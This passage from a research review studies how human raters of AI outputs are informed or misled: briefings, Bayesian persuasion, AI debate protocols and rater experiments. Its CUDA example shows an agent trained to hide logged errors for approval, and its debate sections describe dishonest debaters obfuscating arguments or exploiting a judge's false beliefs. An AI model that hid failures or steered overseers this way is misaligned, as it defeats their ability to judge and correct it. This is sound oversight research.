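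Under these assumptions, an error matters only if it makes a worse action look best. The agent then makes the wrong choice in one situation and behaves as before everywhere else. Each wrong choice reduces the return by at most δ, and the weights of all the steps, 1 + γ + γ² + ..., add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 2, that is 20. The loss would approach 20 only if the agent were almost always in the situation where the rater was wrong. If that situation accounted for 5% of the weighted steps, the loss would be at most 1. If there are several errors, the same bound holds with the largest error as δ.

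The proof has a gap. It assumes that the ideal belief assigns the actions their real values, but the definition requires only that the belief lead to the right labels. Someone can rank two actions correctly while greatly underestimating the difference in their values. A small change in that person's belief could then reverse the label and cause a loss far greater than δ. The bound therefore also requires the assumption that the ideal belief values the actions correctly.

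### The gridworld results

The bound does not cover agents that generalise, so Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with a simulated rater. An agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid, losing 1 point per step. It gained 200 points for reaching the goal and lost 200 for falling off a cliff. A fixed share of its actions were random. The simulated rater labelled 100 random journeys based on its belief about the size of that share, which could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training, with 95% confidence intervals.

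| Randomness the rater assumed | True randomness 0 | True randomness 0.1 | True randomness 0.3 | True randomness 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 ± 0.05 | 3.11 ± 0.15 | −4.07 ± 0.21 | −8.45 ± 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 ± 0.07 | 1.47 ± 0.17 | −4.92 ± 0.22 | −10.91 ± 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 ± 0.05 | −0.88 ± 0.14 | −3.70 ± 0.19 | −8.18 ± 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.11 | −4.14 ± 0.22 | −7.36 ± 0.25 |

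The accurate belief gave the best return when the true randomness was 0, 0.3 or 0.5. The researchers explain that a rater who underestimates the agent's clumsiness teaches it to walk close to the cliffs, where it often falls off. At 0.3 the benefit was small, and the interval for the accurate belief slightly overlaps the one for a belief in perfect performance.

When 10% of the agent's actions were random, a rater who wrongly assumed that none were did better than one who assumed the true rate, with a return of 3.11 against 1.47. The intervals around these returns are far apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Beliefs closer to the truth were not reliably better. When half the actions were random, a rater who assumed 10% did worse than one who assumed none. When none were random, assuming 50% worked about as well as assuming 10%, and better than assuming 30%.

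This is consistent with the theorem, which measures error relative to the ideal belief rather than the accurate one, but it makes the theorem hard to use for designing a briefing. Developers can measure how clumsy an agent is, but to find the ideal belief they may have to train several agents on different labels and compare them.

### When to inform the rater and when to model the rater

If developers can state the missing fact and raters can understand it, briefing raters is simpler than modelling their mistaken beliefs, because developers can then use the labels without correcting for those beliefs. Modelling makes more sense when the missing knowledge is thousands of lines of log or expertise that takes years to acquire. Developers can also use modelling on labels they collected before anyone noticed the mistake.

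Whoever specifies the rater's supposed beliefs in the model can still steer the verdict by changing what the label means, and the rater can't object because they never see the change. Developers also have to avoid correcting the same mistake twice. Suppose they tell a rater about a security flaw and the rater lowers the score to −3. If the correction still assumes that the rater missed the flaw, it will treat the −3 as a score for code the rater believed was working.

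Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting raters' beliefs about the agent by telling them about known limitations, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, and updating them on the agent's behaviour as training proceeds. The CUDA example shows how this could fail. Suppose CUDA installs 10% of the time and the agent correctly stops after the drivers. Raters who know this will read silent logs as harmless (h = 0). Hiding errors then has an apparent return of 2, against 1 for stopping, so the next round of training teaches the agent to hide errors. If the developers now tell the raters that every silent log conceals a failure (h = 1), training switches to attempts with logged errors, worth −2.5. Both briefings were accurate when given, but neither made stopping look best.

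Medical facts do not change as an AI learns, so a rater who has read that doctors treat air under the skin with a drainage tube can keep using that fact as the AI's answers change. For briefings about the agent itself, developers would have to check both whether the raters' beliefs are true and how well the trained agent performs.

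## Why selected true facts can mislead a careful judge

So far the briefers have been developers acting in good faith. But some briefers want a particular verdict. For example, a company may want its product to score well, or training may reward an AI for every approval. A rater may catch a lie by checking it, but it is harder to guard against a briefer who states only true facts and controls which facts the rater learns.

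### A test designed to win approval

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must report the results honestly to a judge. The same mathematics applies to a briefer and a rater. Suppose 30% of an AI's answers are correct, and both the briefer and the rater know this. The rater can't tell which ones are correct, and approves any answer that is at least 50% likely to be correct. Without a briefing, the rater rejects them all.

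The briefer wants as many approvals as possible and gets to design a test. A perfect test would lead the rater to approve 30% of the answers, but a cruder one serves the briefer better. Say the answers recommend drugs and doses, and the test checks only the drug. Every correct answer passes. So do three in seven of the wrong answers, which name the right drug but the wrong dose. For 100 answers, the results are:

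| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The probability that an answer is correct, given that it passes, is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

so the rater approves all 60. The rater knows that the test ignores the dose, how often wrong answers pass, and that the briefer chose the test to win approvals. But an answer that passes really is 50% likely to be correct, so a careful rater still approves it.

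The briefing does not make the rater more accurate. By rejecting everything, the rater would have been right about the 70 wrong answers. With the test, the rater is still right about 70 answers, 30 approved and 40 rejected, but the number of approvals the briefer receives has risen from 0 to 60.

A test that raises the rater's confidence in some answers has to lower it in others, because the average must stay at 30%. The lower confidence doesn't hurt the briefer, since the rater was going to reject those answers anyway. The best test for the briefer therefore leaves the rater certain that the failed answers are wrong and just barely willing to approve the rest.

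Suppose a share p of the answers is correct, and the rater approves an answer only when the probability that it is correct is at least t, where t is higher than p. The briefer can then win approval for at most p/t of the answers. If p is 30% and t is 90%, the rater would approve at most a third of the answers, and only about 3 in 100 answers would be both wrong and approved. Strict standards are therefore a defence, but a strict rater will also reject many correct answers when only weak evidence is available.

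### What the persuasion result assumes

The most important assumption is that the briefer commits to the test in advance and reports every result truthfully. If the briefer could see each answer before deciding whether to write "pass", every answer would pass. The rater would learn nothing from the word and would go back to rejecting everything. A published scoring rubric comes close to such a commitment if its criteria are fixed before anyone applies them.

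Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same even if the briefer can withhold results, as long as the rater knows which test the briefer ran and can verify whatever the briefer reports. They also prove that no other form of communication would win the briefer more than 60% approval from this rater. A briefer who can't fully commit to the test may win fewer approvals. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank's messages are less persuasive when a firm can no longer take them at face value.

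The example also assumes that the rater reasons perfectly, has no other source of information, and starts with the right idea of how many answers are correct. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study persuasion between people who start with different beliefs. This matters a lot for raters. Suppose the rater thinks that 40% of the answers are correct, when really 30% are. The briefer can now use a test that passes every correct answer and two-thirds of the wrong ones. By the rater's reckoning, an answer that passes is 50% likely to be correct:

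$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3}} = 0.5$$

The rater approves about 77 answers out of 100, 47 of which are wrong. The rater's verdicts are right on 53 answers, compared with 70 without a briefing. True information can't lower the average accuracy of a rater who reasons perfectly from accurate beliefs, but it can for one who starts with a false belief.

### When an opponent brings out the missing facts

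An obvious safeguard is to let someone who wants the opposite verdict speak too. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask whether competition between people trying to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. They assume that these people may withhold information, but that the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

A sophisticated, well-informed rater may not need competing briefers. Suppose a briefer has checked both the drug and the dose but mentions only the drug. A rater who knows that the briefer checked both, and that the briefer wants approval, will conclude that the dose was wrong. The same suspicion would not help with the drug-only test, because that briefer never checked the dose and has no result to hide.

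Lay raters often don't know what a briefer has left out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes this difficulty in consultancy, where one AI argues for an assigned answer. If the AI presents no evidence against its answer, the judge can't easily tell whether none exists or the AI is withholding it.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant facts when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. Any fact that hurts one side then helps the other, so someone always has a reason to reveal it. Debate creates this opposition because one AI wins only if the other loses. Two AI companies competing for good ratings may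 both prefer that raters not hear about a weakness their products share, so their interests are not opposed in this way.

In the drug example, an opponent would point out the wrong dose in 30 of the answers that passed, and the rater would approve only the 30 correct ones. This works only if the opponent knows the right dose and the rater can confirm it. Vaccari (2023) explains that a decision-maker can rely on two equally well-informed opponents when misreporting would harm them more than they could gain from it. Writing a false dose does not in itself harm an AI, so the AI will be deterred only if its opponent can expose the falsehood and the judge will believe the opponent.

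### The premise of debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base their proposal on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say experiments must determine whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, they hope that training two AIs to win debates will teach both to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known about the passport problem or the faster service. Alice and Bob continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

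The judge of a debate hears only a few of the possible considerations, as with the briefer's test. But in a debate, each debater answers the other's latest point with the best reply available. If both argue well, those few points are good evidence of how the whole argument would end.

Irving and colleagues support this with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They model the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the program only checks a solution proposed by one AI, it can handle the problems in the class NP. If it judges a debate with polynomially many steps, it can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

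Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to a trillion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false total by doing some addition and subtraction and testing one number.

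The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also let each AI choose which answer to defend, even if both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign opposite answers instead, which forces one AI to defend a false answer.

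### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, but the original proof requires the honest debater to do an amount of computation that grows exponentially. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which a polynomial amount is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who does exponentially more. But these rules require a debater to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. This loses much of the appeal of debate, which is that debaters only need to spell out the part they disagree about.

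When debaters break claims into smaller ones as they go, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the mistake, even if both know there is one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Prime numbers provide an example. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob knows she is wrong. Alice divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of her 1,000 subclaims is false. To show which, Bob would have to factor the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime. If the rules require him to dispute one subclaim, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

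The judge can't accept a critic's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem is not only theoretical.

### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposal, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob wins if neither of them can find a flaw.

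In the prime number example, Bob could give each of the 1,000 subclaims a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice can't factor the number either, so she can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable. But the 0.1% doubts add up, so her whole argument could still fail.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator if the prover has a stable way to break the claim into solvable subclaims. An honest estimator using about as much computation as the prover can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated.

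An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Alice's argument from 1,000 ranges would be unstable even if her number really were prime, because tiny doubts about each range could still add up. A more stable argument might use many software tests to show that a program works, with enough overlap between them that the conclusion can hold despite some doubt about each test.

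This protocol rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for a claim, but some true claims may have none that the prover can produce efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones, and rejecting both is safer. Their original theorem contained an error, which three of them found and fixed. The corrected version, from July 2026, defines stability by the probability of each subclaim taken alone, rather than by its probability given the others.

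### Judges who make predictable mistakes

A debate can also go wrong when both AIs understand everything but the judge holds a false belief. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Her opponent, Bob, may be unable to refute it without premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Prover-estimator debate does not solve this, because the judge must still answer the final, simplest questions correctly.

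A judge who is right about most questions may still be easy to exploit, because the debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer. Suppose a dishonest debater could defend a false conclusion with any one of 200 false premises, such as that antibiotics cure colds. If the judge would believe each premise with a probability of only 1%, independently of the others, the chance that the judge believes at least one is

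$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

A debater who knew the judge's misconceptions well enough would win 87% of the time, unless the opponent could talk the judge out of them.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Voudouris and colleagues argue that good average accuracy is not enough, because a debate protocol has to withstand the worst claims that a debater could steer the judge toward. The concern has some experimental support. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases.

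One reply is to accept only arguments that would survive some mistakes by the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a way to do this. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions of his choice, say 1%. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument holds up whichever 1% of the answers are wrong. In the example above, Bob would overrule the judge on the false premise that the judge believed.

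It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% should be measured over. A judge may be wrong about 1% of the questions that people ordinarily ask, but debaters trained to win may steer toward very unusual questions, and most of those could fall within the 1% that the judge gets wrong. Developers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they still have to assume that the judge answers enough of them correctly. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

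This method is meant for errors that developers can't locate in advance. If developers already know that many judges think antibiotics cure colds, they can correct that belief with a briefing before the debate.

### Juries of varied judges

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could make a debater's task harder, since one judge may reject a false premise that another believes. Suppose each member of a five-person jury independently has a 1% chance of believing any given false premise. The chance that a majority believes a particular premise is about 0.001%. For at least one of 200 such premises, the chance is about 0.2%, compared with 87% for a single judge.

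If all five hold the same false beliefs, the chance remains 87%. Real juries would fall somewhere in between. In experiments with AI judges, Carro and colleagues found that larger panels did not correct a false belief that most members shared. To benefit from a jury, developers would have to choose judges whose mistakes differ, which is difficult without knowing what mistakes each judge makes.

A debater can influence a jury even when the jury reaches the right verdict, because the debater can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*). A rater who judges many debates could carry a misleading impression from one into the next.

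## Experiments with background given before the judgment

A neutral briefing leaves raters to apply the facts themselves. Researchers have tested such briefings on fact-checking, image labelling, offensive language and driving. Without a reference label for comparison, the results can show only that the labels changed, not whether raters became more accurate.

### Three ways to brief a fact-checker

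In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) compared three forms of brief that gave people information about a claim before they checked it. One claim was that Social Security, the US public pension programme, "was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison" and that Franklin Roosevelt got the idea there.

A passage brief is the Wikipedia extract that a search model ranks as most relevant to the claim. For Social Security, the extract covered Francis Townsend, who popularised the idea of a federal pension plan in 1933, and early debates about how to fund the programme. The part that Fan and colleagues print does not mention Wisconsin.

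An entity brief contains the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia page for each person or thing named in the claim. Here it defined social security and identified Roosevelt as the 32nd president, but neither helps a rater decide whether the claim is true.

A question-and-answer brief breaks a claim into questions and answers each one from the web. For this claim, the questions were what social security is, when Roosevelt introduced it and who invented it. The last answer named several political scientists at Wisconsin, including Edwin Witte, who developed the 1934 proposal for a federal pension plan. That nearly settles the claim, but the rater still has to decide whether "basically invented" is fair.

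Crowd-workers wrote some of these question-and-answer briefs, and an AI model trained on those examples wrote the others. Some workers read a professional fact-checker's article about the claim and turned the investigation into questions, and other workers then searched for answers. Under the instructions, question writers could not ask directly whether the claim was true, and the workers answering could not predict a verdict.

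The human brief writers knew how a professional had reached the verdict that the experiment used as the reference label. Developers could rarely reproduce this advantage, and nobody could write such a brief for a claim that no expert had investigated.

### More accuracy and less searching

In an experiment that Fan and colleagues ran three times, crowd-workers marked 500 claims as true, false or in between. They could all search the web, except for known fact-checking sites, and some also received a brief.

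Compared with searching alone, question-and-answer briefs improved accuracy by 10% and cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to about 7. Entity briefs also helped, but passage briefs did not improve accuracy. The human-written briefs worked best. Relevance probably explains the difference between the forms better than truth does, since a true passage about pension funding is little use to someone who needs to know about Wisconsin.

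The researchers also tested graduate students who volunteered to check 100 claims. Question-and-answer briefs improved their accuracy by 4% and cut their time by about 20%. The students spent about twice as long on each claim as the crowd-workers and were more accurate to begin with, so they had less to gain.

About 45% of the crowd-workers who received a human-written brief didn't search, and workers who didn't search were less accurate. Searching may not explain all of the difference, because less careful workers may have chosen not to search. Still, a rater who reads only the brief depends entirely on whoever wrote it.

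Two of the human-written briefs show why this matters. One concerned the claim that the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, has an "overturned record close to 80%". The brief put the typical reversal rate for federal circuits at around 70%, but the Ninth Circuit's rate at 2.5 cases per thousand. The first figure makes sense only as a share of the cases the Supreme Court agreed to review, while the second is a share of all the circuit's decisions. A rater who missed this difference would conclude that the claim was wildly false.

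The other brief was about whether the United States is the world's oldest democracy. It quoted a source that ruled out ancient Athens, defined democracy by "universal suffrage" and concluded that only the United States had been a democracy continuously for more than 200 years. A rater who accepted that definition would mark the claim true, but the dispute is about how to define democracy.

Raters were also poor at telling when they needed to look further. They were only 4% more accurate on claims they called easy than on the others, and they were as accurate on claims they called hard as on those they called medium.

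### Prompts while people label

A fact may be more useful if raters receive it just as they are about to make a mistake. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Project Sidewalk, where volunteers look at street photographs and mark features that matter to wheelchair users, such as curb ramps and obstacles. Newcomers often mistake driveways for curb ramps.

The researchers built an AI model that estimates whether a label is wrong from clues such as its distance from the nearest intersection. If the model flags a label as a likely mistake, a box appears with a tip such as "Do not label driveways as curb ramps." The labeler can keep the label, delete it or look at pictures of common mistakes. This is a borderline case of neutral background, because the tip is general but showing it suggests that the label is wrong.

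Seventeen people labelled eight routes with these prompts and another 17 labelled the same routes without them. Two researchers checked all 3,574 labels, and a third settled their 74 disagreements. The table shows how many labels were correct.

| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Curb ramps | 436 of 923 (47%) | 454 of 477 (95%) |
| All other labels | 911 of 1,168 (78%) | 864 of 1,006 (86%) |
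| Total | 1,347 of 2,091 (64%) | 1,318 of 1,483 (89%) |

Li and colleagues report that precision, the share of labels that are correct, improved by 19.2%. The difference in the pooled totals is larger, presumably because people who placed many wrong labels count for more in those totals. The two groups placed similar numbers of correct labels, so the prompts don't seem to have made people too cautious to label real problems.

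Curb ramps account for 464 of the 579 fewer wrong labels, so the prompts seem to have worked mainly by correcting one common misconception. One participant said they had labelled driveways as curb ramps until they read on the page of common mistakes that driveways did not count. Both groups could consult illustrated examples throughout, so the timing of the prompts may have mattered as well as their content.

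The prompts made no measurable difference to how much people learned. Scores on a quiz about the five kinds of label rose by 1.35 points without prompts and 1.31 with them. Eight of the 17 people with prompts felt that an AI was watching them, compared with none in the other group. Li and colleagues suspect that this feeling encouraged more careful work.

The AI was much less reliable for obstacles and damaged surfaces. The paper's results report that only 36.2% of obstacle prompts and 37.7% of damaged-surface prompts were right, although its discussion gives the same figures as false-alarm rates. Participants rejected 83% and 73% of these prompts, respectively. They had already decided for themselves before the prompt appeared, which may have made it easier to disagree.

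### Training raters with known answers

Developers can also train raters on examples with known answers and let them work out what they were getting wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Participants had to pick the human text in each pair. One randomly chosen group learned the right answer after every pair, and the other learned the answers only at the end.

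The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group, and only the group with feedback improved during the experiment. The researchers gave no advice about what to look for.

Participants began with false beliefs about AI writing, for example that it would be stiff and hard to read. In the group without immediate feedback, the odds of a right answer were about eight times as high when the participant found the human text easier to read. With feedback, the odds were about three times as high, which suggests that people relied less on readability once they saw that it led to wrong answers. A few participants without feedback were wrong almost every time, apparently because they kept using a bad rule.

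Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Milička and colleagues found that people without feedback were least accurate at the highest level of confidence, where they were right less than half the time. In the feedback group, highly confident answers were usually correct. A company that gave extra weight to confident raters would therefore have made its labels worse in the group without feedback and better in the group with it.

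Written advice seems to work less well than examples. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment with GPT-3 text, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Milička and colleagues note that training with labelled examples had a significant effect in that experiment, but advice about which signs to trust did not.

This kind of training needs questions with known answers. Researchers already know who wrote each text, but a company that wants ratings of new medical advice has to pay experts to establish the answers first. The company also can't be sure that what raters learn will carry over to questions outside the training set.

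### When context changes what counts as offensive

A fact can sometimes change a rater's label even when there is no correct answer to check the label against. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied how people label tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find rude are ordinary. They first trained an AI classifier on an existing set of labelled tweets. Among tweets the dataset labelled inoffensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English associated with white users.

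The researchers then asked crd-workers to label 1,351 tweets, collecting five labels per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The researchers encouraged a third group to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was as follows.

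| | No context | Dialect | Likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

When Sap and colleagues scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average for the first question fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of context. For the second question, only the information about race made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

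The context may have corrected a misunderstanding. A rater who learns that a word is a friendly greeting in the author's dialect has a good reason to stop calling it offensive. But about 75% of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. In that case the labels would change even if the raters understood the tweets no better.

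The experiment can't separate these explanations or show whether raters became more lenient toward abusive tweets as well as harmless ones. Labels from fluent speakers of the dialect would have been a useful comparison, though even fluent speakers might disagree about what could offend "anyone". The information about dialect could also be wrong, because it came from a statistical model based on the words in a tweet, not from the tweet's author.

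### A video of good or bad driving

Dandekar and colleagues, whose theory concerns raters' beliefs about what an AI can do, also tested whether changing those beliefs changes the raters' labels. They randomly assigned 259 people to watch a simulated self-driving car drive well, to watch it drift across lanes and crash, or to watch no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one along the same route. Both drives were legal, but the faster one would be more dangerous if the car made a mistake.

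The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, then removed a few more at random so that each group had 46. They analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. In those answers, people who had seen the car crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015).

Cliff's delta for the difference was 0.31. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person from the first group gave more cautious answers than one from the second, minus the probability of the reverse. Without ties, those probabilities would be about 66% and 34%. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for bad driving and 0.847 for good), although a modest effect could easily go undetected with groups of 46.

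The study shows that a video can change labels, but not that it made them more accurate. As with the cliff road, the better choice depends on the trained car's skill, and the researchers did not train a car on these labels. The two videos can't both be typical of the same car, so a developer who picks the video has some influence over the labels, even if the car really drove as shown.

Keeping only the most confident answers makes the groups harder to compare. If a video changed how confident people were about certain clips, the answers left in each group would be about different clips, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

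### Checking labels by the agent they produce

When there is no correct label, researchers can train an agent on the raters' labels and measure how well it performs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this with a delivery game. A vehicle loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The raters learned these rules and then compared short clips of the vehicle's journey.

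The researchers taught one group to add up the points in each clip and another to judge how much each clip improved or damaged the vehicle's prospects. The two methods can lead to different choices, because a vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination may earn more points in the clip than one driving straight toward it. A third group received no training in how to compare clips.

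Each group had ten people, who each labelled 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought labels significantly closer to the method taught (p < 0.01). In a separate experiment with around 40 people per group, displaying the relevant number beside each clip had a similar effect, even though nobody told the raters to use it.

The researchers then used the labels to train agents. Labels from raters who had learned to judge the vehicle's prospects produced near-perfect driving more often than labels from untrained raters. Labels from raters who had learned to add up points gave comparatively poor results, even when the training algorithm assumed that raters judged clips this way. These raters had followed their training, and nobody could have discovered from the labels alone that the resulting agents would be worse.

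Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also taught raters in one game and collected their labels in another. Training raters to add up points carried over to the new game, but training them to judge prospects did not. The researchers suspect that raters were too tired to apply this harder method after learning both it and a new game.

This check works because a game has a score. Developers could use a similar check for software that must pass tests. It would be harder to apply to medical advice or offensive tweets, where someone must again decide what is correct in order to measure the trained system's performance.

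### When researchers measure only agreement

When researchers have no reference label or score to check raters against, they often measure whether a briefing makes raters agree more. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), political science students divided contributions to French citizen consultations into separate arguments. After a live meeting that explained the task and showed model answers, their average disagreement about where to divide the texts fell from 0.10 to 0.08 on a standard measure. *The GDN-CC Dataset* credits the meeting with greatly improving quality, but disagreement can also fall because a meeting teaches all the raters to make the same mistake.

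A before-and-after comparison like this also has no group that went without the meeting, and raters may improve through practice alone. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who labelled attempts at social influence and found signs that they became more competent as they worked, with a larger effect among experts. The changes also affected the performance of language models trained on their labels. A company that briefs its raters halfway through a project could easily mistake such improvement for the effect of the briefing.

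Selecting items on which raters disagreed can also make context look more helpful than it is. *Why They Link* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut, 2026) examined whether expertise and extra context would help with tweets on which earlier labellers had disagreed about why the tweet's author included a link. Context matters in such cases. For example, one tweet promised a free stream of a sports match, but the link led only to a news site. However, some of the original disagreement will have been due to chance, so labellers would probably agree more in a second round even without new information. A fair test would have a comparison group relabel the same tweets without the context.

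### AI judges with extra context

AI models that act as judges don't always benefit from background either. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judged 310 summaries of articles. When given the article, the judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good summaries and its accuracy on bad ones) of 0.769. Adding a correct summary written by a person removed most of the benefit of having the article.

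The judge seems to have relied mainly on the human summary, which was correct but left out much of the article. A human rater with a model answer might also penalise a true statement because it isn't in the model answer, but this experiment had no human raters.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested how context affects AI judges' decisions about whether requests and replies are safe. Information explaining the request consistently helped on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another. Completely irrelevant information had little effect on most of the judges.

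## Experiments with AI explanations and AI-gathered evidence

When raters see more of an AI assistant's work, from its search results to its verdict, they have less to work out themselves and the AI has more influence over the label. Researchers have tested how much of this work raters should see.

### What an explanation can add to the evidence

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value information by how much it could improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner, who draws every conclusion that the available facts support. Let x be the facts of a case, including everything the AI used, and ŷ the AI's verdict. The AI produces its explanation z from x and ŷ alone. If R is the best average score that the reasoner can reach with the information in brackets, then

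$$R(x, \hat{y}, z) = R(x, \hat{y})$$

An explanation based only on what a rater can already see adds nothing for a perfect reasoner, who could have worked out everything in it. Real people overlook things and reason badly, so such an explanation may still help them make better use of what they can see.

But raters rarely have everything the AI used. For the lay rater judging the reply about lung surgery, a quotation from a medical textbook on how doctors treat air under the skin is a new fact. The AI's argument that the quotation shows the reply is wrong may add no further facts. The argument can save the rater some thinking, or lead the rater to a conclusion that the quotation doesn't support.

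An explanation can also misrepresent how the AI reached its verdict. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation accurately reflects the AI's reasoning from whether people find it understandable and whether it helps them, and warns that a readable but inaccurate explanation can give users unjustified confidence. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not, on average, significantly improve decision quality.

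### Early experiments with critiques and explanations

Some of the first experiments tested whether AI-written criticism helps people find more faults. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues reported that people judging summaries produced more criticisms when they could accept or edit ones written by an AI. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) tested this on answers about climate change. GPT-4 criticised each answer and quoted Wikipedia to support its objections on points of science. For one test, the researchers wrote 30 examples, each with a particular fault. A majority of three raters found the fault in 77% of the examples with the critiques and in 60% without them.

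That is a difference of about five examples. Every example contained a fault, so the test could not show how often a critique would convince raters of a fault that wasn't there. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that looked for bugs in code, outperformed individual people. But according to Jain and colleagues' summary, people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

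Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Eighty crowd-workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Workers without help were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those given ten Wikipedia passages and 74% for those given an explanation that ChatGPT wrote from the same passages. Judging a claim took about 2.5 minutes with the passages and about 1 minute with the explanation.

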